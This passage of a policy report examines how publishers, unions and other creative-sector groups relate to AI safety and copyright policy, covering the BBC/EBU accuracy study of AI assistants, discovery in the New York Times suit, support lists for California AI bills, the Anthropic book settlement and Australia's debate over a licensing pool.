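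Three start-ups, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, have told the coalition they plan to build the standard into their products. They sit between publishers and AI companies, so they can record the sale or fetch of an article but can't see what a chatbot does with it afterwards.

AI companies have agreed more readily to opt-outs. In November, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a shared instruction that keeps a site's pages out of AI training, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. To honour an opt-out, a company only has to read a file on the publisher's site, whereas SPUR's scheme would require it to give publishers information they could use to ask for more money. Sweeting thinks legal liability or a government mandate could give companies the missing incentive, but notes that laws requiring a particular technical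 standard have a poor record.

Publishers have begun to ask governments for help. In October 2026, seven newspaper and magazine associations from Europe and Canada asked for tools to control AI uses of their articles, see those uses and get paid for them. They wanted a commitment in that month's EU-Canada summit declaration, and they backed SPUR's standard (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). They proposed no legal text, and the monitoring they wanted would track uses of their articles.

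### Broadcasters test AI assistants

Creative-sector groups have come closest to testing how models behave in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?"

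Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Significant problem of any kind | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
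| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

A fifth of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. It credited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

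Assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed stories. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters.

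The BBC had run a smaller test some months earlier. Among answers in the BBC's own sample, the share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds. Models have improved a great deal since, so the mid-2025 figures are weak evidence about today's products.

The study has other limits. The journalists worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use, and whether an answer gives "enough context" is partly a matter of opinion. Each question also asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's material where possible, which most people don't do and which may have produced more sourcing errors than normal use would. But all four assistants got the same instruction, so it doesn't explain why Gemini's sourcing was so much worse.

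Based on the results, the broadcasters called on developers to reduce errors and regularly publish their error rates for each language and country. They also wanted more control over their content and clearer links to it. They asked regulators to consider how to improve news in AI assistants, including by making public broadcasters' work easier to find. When it announced the study, the EBU (2025) said that assistants need continuing independent monitoring and that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

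That last demand is for an audit of model behaviour. It is relevant to safety even in the narrow sense, because false information about an earthquake can harm readers. Some of the other demands would mainly help the broadcasters, but a developer could meet the demand for accuracy without paying any of them, so it is more than a request for licence fees.

### What plaintiffs can inspect in court

Lawsuits give copyright owners much deeper access. In American courts, each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI had still not reached trial in October 2026. By then the newspaper's lawyers had won access to both training data and users' conversations.

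Lawyers and experts for the Times and the *Daily News* searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines (software-based computers) that OpenAI set up and controlled, so they depended on the company to preserve their work. They spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024. OpenAI's engineers then erased the search data on one of the machines. The engineers recovered most of it, but without the original folders and file names, which the lawyers needed to show where their clients' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the system that the plaintiffs had requested.

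The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's chat logs to see how often it repeated their articles to ordinary users, partly because OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating the chatbot to get its examples. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and that the order invaded users' privacy. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

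Researchers could learn far more about a model from twenty million real conversations than from 2,709 answers to test questions. Safety researchers would like to know how often people ask ChatGPT for dangerous help and how often they get it. But a protective order restricts confidential material to the lawyers, their approved experts and the court, who can use it only for the lawsuit. An expert who found a dangerous answer could not simply publish it or send it to a regulator. A regulator with its own legal powers could demand records from OpenAI directly, but the Times's lawsuit gives it no new powers.

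The secrecy is reasonable because the logs contain private conversations and the training data may include trade secrets. Some evidence becomes public when the parties attach it to their arguments or a judge unseals it, which is how people learned much of what they know about Meta's and Anthropic's use of pirated books. But what becomes public depends on the copyright dispute, so a serious safety problem that neither side needs to mention could remain secret.

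### Certificates and labels for pictures

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies AI developers who train only on data that they own or have licensed, that is in the public domain, or that is under a suitable open licence. Ed Newton-Rex founded it in January 2024, after resigning from Stability AI because he disagreed with its position that unlicensed training was fair use. Universal Music and the Association of American Publishers endorsed the scheme when it began.

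Applicants for the certificate describe their data sources in writing, explain how they check the rights and agree to keep records. The certificate therefore depends heavily on their honesty. It helps customers who want to avoid copyright claims, and it helps rightsholders by rewarding developers who buy licences. Like the disclosure rules, it does not cover a model's abilities.

Provenance labels apply to individual pictures instead. The best-known standard comes from C2PA, a group that the BBC, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits, including any use of AI. Software can then detect changes to the record. This gives photographers a more durable credit and viewers some help in recognising fakes.

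A signature shows where the record came from, but the record can still be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates for one camera model after a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. People can also remove a label by taking a screenshot, so a picture without one may be genuine or fake.

### What a safety auditor could borrow

The broadcasters' method would transfer best to safety audits. A safety auditor could also put the same questions to several models, hide the models' names from the people rating the answers, and repeat the test on a schedule. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists some problems that safety testers look for, such as overconfidence and sycophancy (changing an answer to suit how a user phrases the question). The auditor would need biologists or security experts instead of journalists, and could not publish questions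 that might help an attacker. The auditor would also need a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that someone else later unlocks.

SPUR has also run simulated attacks, testing publishers' defences by imitating scrapers, according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. AI developers call simulated attacks red-teaming and use them to look for weaknesses in their models, whereas SPUR's tests were of the publishers' own websites.

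SPUR's record format could be adapted for reporting incidents. A similar system could record each time an AI agent ran a program or triggered a safety filter, and send those records to a regulator. The current reports would not be enough, because each publisher receives only the events about its own work, and the minimal version leaves out the conversation.

An auditor could borrow the courts' arrangements for confidential access, which include secure computers, approved experts and a judge to settle disputes. The auditor would not have the plaintiffs' right of access, since that comes from a copyright claim. Litigation is also too slow, because a safety auditor may need to find a problem before the company releases the model. The Times's lawyers searched the training data nearly a year after they sued, and by then the public had been using the models for much longer.

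Certificates based mainly on a company's own account would be a poor substitute for testing. A developer usually knows which datasets it bought, but it may not know that its new model can carry out a cyberattack until somebody tests for that ability.

Under the White House agreement, AI companies hire their own auditors. Music offers a better model to copy, a body with a legal right to inspect the books and choose the auditor. An artist who doubts a royalty statement chooses the accountant who checks it, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective can examine a streaming service's books without the service's permission.

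## When have creative-sector groups backed AI safety laws?

The clearest case is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and an association of voice actors supported it. No creative-sector group appears on the official lists of supporters for its successor, SB 53. In 2025, music groups and unions helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, though mainly to protect laws that concerned their own members. Signatures and registered positions are better evidence than general calls for "responsible AI" because they require a group to take a position on a particular bill.

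### Actors and SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that caused at least $500 million in damage. Under the final terms, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training a very large model. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

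Creative-sector groups took an interest late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, lists 39 supporters of the bill, mostly AI safety groups, technology companies and investors. The only union was SEIU California, which represents service workers.

SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 in September, after both houses had passed the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) describes the letter. The union pointed to the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also described harms AI had already done to its members, including deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses, and called the bill "a measured first step".

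The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that the union had never before backed an AI bill that didn't directly concern its own industry. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on digital replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

On 24 September, more than 125 entertainment figures published their own letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) names many of them, including the songwriter Diane Warren. SAG-AFTRA's president, chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board also signed. A week earlier, Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas that the union wanted. The signatories thanked him for those and wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

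SB 1047 would not have given performers any payment, credit or control over their work, so their support for it is good evidence that people in the creative sector will back a frontier safety measure for its own sake. The bill also required independent audits, but reports of the two letters supporting it emphasise testing and safeguards and do not mention the audits.

The union and the celebrities probably risked little by supporting SB 1047, however. The union had not sponsored the bill and endorsed it only after both houses had passed it. Newsom had already signed the two replica bills when the celebrities wrote, so they no longer risked losing those. It is also unclear how well the celebrities knew the bill. Someone in touch with them told The Verge that many had read the whole text, but this person was anonymous and seems to have sympathised with them.

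### One letter for two kinds of transparency

The voice actors went further in linking copyright to safety. On 19 September 2024 the president of their association, NAVA (2024), and a fellow of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. They argued that together the bills would create "transparency and accountability obligations" for companies and regulate the safe development of AI.

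Their argument fits the broad sense of safety better than the narrow one. They began with a faked recording of Kamala Harris's voice, a natural concern for voice actors, and did not mention cyberattacks or weapons. But they treated disclosure of training data and oversight of frontier models as parts of the same project, which few other creative-sector groups have done. Newsom signed the disclosure bill, AB 2013, and vetoed the frontier-model bill, SB 1047.

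The Center for AI and Digital Policy later supported SB 53, while NAVA sponsored AB 412, a bill that would have let copyright owners ask whether a developer had trained on their works.

### Who supported SB 53 and AB 412?

After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which the legislature passed and Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Catastrophic risks are those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

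California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in early September to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

That committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists 56 supporters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 34 for AB 412 on 23 June 2026. Three names are on both lists:

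- the California Federation of Labor Unions, which speaks for unions in many industries;
- TechEquity Action, an advocacy group concerned with the technology industry;
- Transparency Coalition.ai, which campaigns for openness about AI.

Using the Senate's list for SB 53 instead, from the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), adds a fourth, the California Democratic Party. None of the four is a creative-sector group. SAG-AFTRA, NAVA, the Writers Guild of America West and Professional Photographers of America all supported AB 412, but none registered support for SB 53.

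The result depends slightly on which lists one compares. An earlier Senate analysis of AB 412, from June 2026, includes the Animation Guild and the Entertainment Union Coalition, but the later one does not. The Assembly privacy committee's March 2025 analysis has a much shorter list, with more writers and songwriters.

| List of AB 412 supporters | Names on it | Also on the Assembly's SB 53 list (56 names) | Also on the Senate's SB 53 list (48 names) |
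|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier in June 2026 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 June 2026 | 34 | 3 | 4 |

The overlap is small on every count, and the loss of the audits does not easily explain it. In August 2025, while SB 53 still included the audits, 34 organisations signed *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a joint letter supporting the bill. The letter came from Encode, a youth-led AI policy group and one of the bill's sponsors. The signatories included AI safety researchers, a children's advocacy group and a council of ironworkers' unions, but no creative-sector group.

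Transparency Coalition.ai is the clearest link between the two campaigns. It signed the August letter and helped AB 412's sponsors with the technical argument. Some people doubted that developers could search their training data. The group replied that software had matched pictures, text and audio by digital fingerprint for 30 years, and that good records would also help developers comply with AB 2013.

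### The same opponents

The two bills' opponents overlapped far more than their supporters, who mostly worked separately. Nine organisations opposed SB 53 or opposed it unless amended, and all nine also opposed AB 412. They include business and technology associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

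Artists and safety groups could each lose allies by joining forces, even against a common opponent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it, but firmly opposed AB 412. Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, wrote in support of that bill, and its backing helped counter the claim that the rules were unworkable for developers. Anthropic is also a defendant in several copyright suits, so it might have been less willing to join a campaign that also wanted to open its training data to copyright owners.

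### What a missing name can show

Creative-sector groups that did not register support for SB 53 did not necessarily oppose it. None registered opposition, and some may have liked the bill but had no staff to spare to write a letter.

Lists of supporters also depend on whom the sponsors asked. Three advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53, while two artists' associations and an actors' union sponsored AB 412. Each set of sponsors probably started with people it knew, so the small overlap between the lists may reflect the sponsors' contacts more than illustrators' views on catastrophic risk.

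The lists also have mistakes and gaps. Encode appears three times under slightly different names on the Assembly's list for SB 53, and one art directors' union local appears twice on the June 2026 list for AB 412. Anthropic is on the Assembly's list for SB 53 but not on the Senate's, which staff had checked two days earlier. In July 2025 the Digital Media Licensing Association, the trade body for picture libraries, sent the Senate a letter in favour of AB 412 (*Support AB 412*, 2025), but the association is missing from the June 2026 list.

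The official record can also miss support that comes late. The June 2024 list for SB 1047 included no actors' union, though SAG-AFTRA's leaders later championed the bill publicly. A creative-sector group could likewise have written to Newsom about SB 53 in the last weeks before he signed it. But SAG-AFTRA must have known about this kind of legislation from SB 1047, and SB 53 went through months of hearings. The union's absence from the record suggests at least that SB 53 was not a priority for it.

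### The federal ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Human Artistry Campaign wrote to the Senate's leaders the next day to oppose the ban. Thirty-three of the campaign's more than 180 member organisations signed the letter. Most came from music, and the rest included unions and associations for actors, stage crews, choreographers and literary agents. No association of news publishers, photographers or stock libraries signed. The RIAA, which had helped to found the campaign, did not sign either.

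The signatories warned that the ban would threaten state laws against deepfakes and proposals to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The ban would also cancel laws that made AI companies disclose their training material, so creators would struggle to prove that a company had copied their work. They wrote that the bill would "undermine public safety", but none of their examples involved severe harm from frontier models.

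They did not object to all preemption. They pointed out that Congress usually sets minimum federal protections before it overrides state law, and that this bill set none. Their position leaves room for a bargain like the one in the NO FAKES Act, which would give performers a federal right but preempt future state laws on digital replicas.

In the Senate, supporters tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so a state that kept regulating AI would lose that money. Over the last weekend of June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, tried to save the ban by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against voice cloning.

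Critics said that states might be unable to enforce even a law covered by the exceptions if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. A company accused of cloning a singer's voice could have tried to use that phrase in its defence.

At least one music group, Songwriters of North America, rejected the compromise. On 30 June its executive director, McAnally (2025), told senators that the compromise was still too friendly to technology companies. McAnally argued that state laws had been the only quick way for many songwriters to fight unauthorised uses of their work, and that any moratorium would weaken future protections as well as existing ones. An exception for the ELVIS Act would have preserved a law on voices, but it would not have helped a state that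 later wanted to regulate the copying of songs.

Blackburn abandoned the deal that night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate agreed early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

### How much did musicians matter?

Blackburn cared about musicians and had a large influence on the outcome. Cruz put the ELVIS Act into the compromise to win her vote, and he later said the ban could have passed easily if she had not backed out. She had been making the musicians' case for weeks. Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium from One Big Beautiful* (2025) quotes her as saying in June that "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress had passed a federal law.

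But the compromise failed even though it already protected the music industry's favourite state law. Other people had strong objections. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised a letter against the ban that most Republican governors signed. Many state legislators and attorneys general also opposed it, as did AI safety advocates, the child safety group Common Sense Media and parents whose children had died after harm online. One of those parents, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says drove her son to suicide. In her speech to the Senate, Blackburn mentioned children before entertainers.

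Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, but didn't name any music group. That is weak evidence that music groups mattered little, since he also left out the Republican governors. The governors were probably more important than the musicians, because they made opposition to the ban respectable in Cruz's own party. The music industry mainly helped by giving one Republican senator from Tennessee an early reason to care about the issue.

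The ban had more support than the final margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, and the head of Common Sense Media said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

The vote against the ban also protected state safety laws, which the Human Artistry Campaign had not mentioned. California was still working on SB 53, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill with higher penalties. Under the ban, both states could have lost federal money for enforcing such laws. Musicians' groups that never registered support for SB 53 therefore helped make it possible.

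Safety campaigners can't count on the same help next time. If Congress proposed a bill that gave performers strong federal protection against voice cloning but cancelled state laws on frontier models, some music groups would have good reason to accept it. McAnally's letter suggests that songwriters would also want protection for their songs. After the vote, the RIAA's Mitch Glazier said that federal and state governments both had "a critical role to play" in protecting creators, so the labels could still take either side.

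### Two statements in 2026

In March 2026 SAG-AFTRA signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint statement on keeping people in control of AI. So the union was still interested in the wider risks of AI after SB 1047. But signing a declaration commits a union to less than supporting a bill does, because a declaration doesn't require a vote or bind any company.

On 16 September, 20 organisations signed a letter demanding binding safety standards and independent audits of AI companies. None was a creative-sector group. SAG-AFTRA had supported annual independent audits two years earlier as part of SB 1047, so it could have signed without changing its position. It may have disagreed with some of the wording, or the organisers may not have asked it to sign.

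No creative-sector group is known to have taken a position on the frontier safety bills that members of Congress proposed in late 2026. It is early to draw conclusions, because groups often wait until a bill is close to becoming law, as SAG-AFTRA did in 2024.

### Why unions cross over more than companies

Performers' unions represent people whom AI can harm in ways that have nothing to do with copyright. An actor may lose a job to a digital replica or find her face in a pornographic video. "We're the canaries in the coal mine," SAG-AFTRA board member Jason Winston George told The Verge. The union's members had also been on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, so they had thought about the technology more than most workers.

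Unions are also used to supporting other workers. When Newsom signed the two replica bills, SAG-AFTRA published a statement saying that AI threatened "workers in all fields, in all industries everywhere". Service workers supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and ironworkers supported SB 53, although neither bill dealt with their pay. Members will see a union leader's support for such a bill as normal union work.

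Some performers joined mainly because they distrust large technology companies. The comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing" but said the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. The director Adam McKay complained that big companies were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight. People who distrust these companies can support a safety law without accepting every prediction of catastrophe. Many musicians and journalists share that distrust after their disputes with Google, Facebook and YouTube.

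Companies have different incentives, because some record labels, picture libraries and news publishers now sell licences to AI developers. A rightsholder with such a contract has some reason not to annoy its customer by backing a safety law that brings it no money. This is only part of the explanation, since many of the same companies are willing to sue AI developers.

Trade bodies also have a narrower job than unions. Their members pay them to defend copyright and may disagree about everything else, so taking a position on biological weapons could start an argument among them with no obvious benefit.

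Hollywood took up AI safety while SB 1047 was before the legislature, but California's news publishers had a more immediate concern because their industry was still arguing about money from technology platforms. In August 2024 Newsom arranged a deal for Google and the state to pay for journalism and an AI accelerator, replacing proposals to tax technology platforms to support local journalism. Leaders of several journalists' unions called the agreement "disastrous".

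The difference between unions and companies is real, but the evidence for it comes from very few cases. The art directors' union, the Writers Guild of America West and a local of the American Federation of Musicians all supported AB 412 but did not register support for SB 53. SAG-AFTRA is the only large creative union that clearly campaigned for a frontier safety bill, and it did so only once, in the last month before the veto.

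## Do payment deals end the other demands?

A payment usually ends the recipient's dispute with the company that paid. It has rarely stopped publishers, record labels or authors from suing other developers, and many companies that have licensed work to AI developers still sign letters calling for transparency. Signing a letter takes little effort, though, and the deals have revealed very little about training data.

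Payment deals could weaken a coalition by reducing some members' need for its other demands. Suppose a newspaper group, a picture library and thousands of freelance photographers campaign together for a law requiring AI developers to disclose their training data. A developer then buys licences from the newspaper group and the library. Both now know that the developer uses their work and have a contract to enforce, so they need the law less. The photographers need it as much as before, but they have lost the allies who could afford lobbyists and lawyers.

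Deals could also strengthen the campaign. Each licence helps other owners argue in court that a market for training data exists and that unlicensed copying harms it. A developer that pays per use has to keep a record of how many uses it makes. Owners can spend some of the money on more lawsuits.

### A settlement about piracy

The largest test so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors and publishers. In his June 2025 fair use ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic got its books. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from the collections Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers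 about licences but let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the printed copies that Anthropic had bought. Only the claims over the pirated library remained for trial. The settlement is weak evidence of a market for training licences, because Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over piracy and already had a lawful way to get books without a licence. HarperCollins's 2024 deal with an unnamed technology company is a better example. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the deal was for $5,000 per book, split between author and publisher.

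### What the authors got

Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the 482,460 books in the settlement by April 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Only 350 people or companies validly opted out in time. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, relays a calculation that about $1.38 billion remains after lawyers' fees and other costs, or roughly $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed books.

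Authors and publishers normally split the payment for each book equally if the publishing contract is still in force. An author with one book would then get about $1,560. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, can expect about $21 million. Many authors resent the split because they wrote the books and feel they suffered most from the copying.

Other authors got nothing because their books did not qualify. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Several Italian publishers and some individual authors asked for a longer list. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, refused, noting that owners of unlisted books could still sue. But they would have to find their own lawyers, and the lack of registration would weaken many of their claims. Here money did divide the authors, because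 those on the list had good reason to want a quick settlement, even if those left off had reason to want a different one.

The payments have been slow to arrive. Two groups of lawyers appealed in August 2026 because the judge had excluded them from the fees, and a class member appealed partly over the unregistered books.

### What Anthropic had to destroy and reveal

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic can keep its scans of printed books. It must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, but the clause gives no outsider a right to check. Any legal duty to preserve evidence takes priority, so the suits filed by about 100 authors and publishers who opted out could delay the destruction.

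The settlement gave authors one useful kind of disclosure. They can search a database by title, author or publisher to find out whether the settlement covers a book, and so whether Anthropic downloaded it. No law in force gives them this information. But the administrator does not publish the full list of covered books, and the database doesn't show whether Anthropic trained a model on a particular book.

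Authors and other outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of which books it used for training. In the settlement agreement, the company states that it has not commercially released any language model trained on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. The statement does not mention Books3. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on parts of all three collections. The statement and the finding could both be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were never released commercially. Anthropic had given the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what went into different models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled, and the settlement does not require Anthropic to publish it.

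Besides money, some authors wanted Claude to name its sources, or Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. The authors' lawyers had negotiated over past copying, so anyone who wanted a continuing say over Claude had to seek it by other means.

### Did the settlement end the fight?

The settlement leaves authors free to sue Anthropic over anything Claude produces and anything the company did after 25 August 2025. They gave up claims over past copying and training but did not license future training. The deal does not protect other developers, because it set no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out.

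The settlement also made such lawsuits more attractive to law firms. The judge cut the lawyers' fee to $101.5 million, which is still nearly four times the value of their hours at their usual rates. This supports the idea that one settlement helps pay for the next lawsuit, though the money goes to lawyers and not to the groups that campaign for disclosure.

The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers seem to have had some input into the settlement, according to Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History*. The Guild was suing OpenAI at the time and still is. It also supports the TRAIN Act, a federal bill that would let copyright owners subpoena training records, as Giella reports. This support shows that the Guild has not dropped the demand, but it may date from before the settlement, so it doesn't prove that payment changed nothing.

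### Companies with licences

Many companies take payment from one AI developer while suing another. The New York Times licenses its articles to Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Getty sells pictures to OpenAI and is suing Stability AI. Warner settled with Suno and Udio, then sued Anthropic.

Some publishers with AI licensing deals still call for transparency. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023 and signed an open letter calling for transparency about training data a month later. It now sits on the board of the SPUR coalition alongside other publishers with AI deals, though Le Monde's chief executive sees little need for the coalition.

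Supporting a specific bill is stronger evidence of a group's commitment than signing a letter. No record-label associations or stock libraries are among AB 412's official supporters, which fits the theory that well-paid copyright owners lose interest in disclosure that mainly helps individuals. But they may never have been interested in such a bill, because they can afford to sue and inspect the data that way.

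Outsiders know little about what most licences contain. The Anthropic agreement is public because a judge has to approve a class-action settlement. Private licences need no such approval, and companies usually keep the price, duration and any audit rights secret. That makes it hard to tell how often deals create reporting duties. Yahoo's collective licence divides the money by use, so it must involve some counting, whereas the Anthropic settlement required none.

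### Australia considers a pool

Governments can also offer payment in return for letting developers copy works without permission. Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026, AI companies offered to set up a fund for creatives, and Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock-exchange listing, according to *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026).

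The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to reject the idea a week later. He said in a speech that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). The record industry's Annabelle Herd told AI companies it was time "to get on with licensing" (Jenke, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, 2026).

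In September a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to allow AI training on local content after all (Information Age, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, 2026). According to press reports, one option was a safe harbour from copyright claims for developers who paid into a pool or signed a set number of deals with rightsholders.

The News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 other signatories wrote to Albanese on 19 October to oppose these ideas. The signatories included the Authors Guild, the RIAA and several photographers' associations. They argued that the plan would let developers take works first and leave owners to opt out through "burdensome registries or unworkable technical means". They expected the pool to be too small to pay everyone properly. They also warned that companies could "launder infringement" by training in Australia and selling the model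 elsewhere, and that the plan would break international copyright treaties.

A quota of deals could divide rightsholders even more sharply than private licences do, because private licences don't affect the claims of owners who haven't signed. If a developer needed 20 deals to qualify, it could sign the 20 owners with the largest catalogues, and an illustrator or a regional newspaper might then be unable to sue.

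Some signatories had apparent reasons to like a pool. Country Press Australia had done well from bargaining jointly with Google and Facebook, but a pool would let developers copy without negotiating with each owner. Several collecting bodies also signed, including Spain's CEDRO and America's Copyright Clearance Center, although foreign bodies would probably not have run the Australian pool. Publishers remember that Google and Facebook lost interest in paying for news once the political pressure eased.

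The letter is good evidence that these groups want control as well as payment, since they turned down a scheme that offered money. It doesn't show that they also want inspection, because they didn't ask Albanese to make developers disclose their training data or submit to audits, even though he was reconsidering the rules and listening to 60 organisations.

The government had released no draft law when the Digital Creators Coalition wrote to Albanese on 2 November. The coalition added that a fund reserved for Australians would break the country's free trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American copyright owners. It also noted that the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended waiting three years before creating any copyright exemption for AI. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's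 AI Copyright Options* (2026) reports that the options in the government's consultation would let owners block training through digital protections. Some artists in Albanese's constituency have objected to that approach. The Copyright Alliance was still campaigning on the issue in late November, with a blog post by Kim (2026), *A Global Phenomenon Part II*.

### What the White House offers

The American government has offered rightsholders much less. In March 2026 the White House published its national AI legislative framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. The White House said it believes training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but that courts should decide the question and Congress should do nothing to influence them. It also suggested that Congress consider a voluntary licensing or collective system, so that rightsholders could negotiate together with AI companies without breaking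 antitrust law.

News publishers wanted a similar exemption in 2022 for talks with Google and Facebook. An exemption could help small owners, who have little bargaining power individually. But the framework would not require AI companies to negotiate. If courts decide that training is fair use, developers won't need a training licence, and owners will have little to sell except access to material that crawlers can't reach and the right to show it in answers. If owners win, a collective licence could be worth a great deal.

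In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI and told the court that the country has a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that such training violates copyright law. Judges don't have to agree, but a copyright owner deciding whether to accept a low offer now has to consider that the federal government supports the other side.

None of the framework's copyright proposals that Giella describes would require developers to disclose their training data. If collective licensing developed under the framework, any duty to disclose would have to come from the licensing contracts.

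### Copyright inside larger bills

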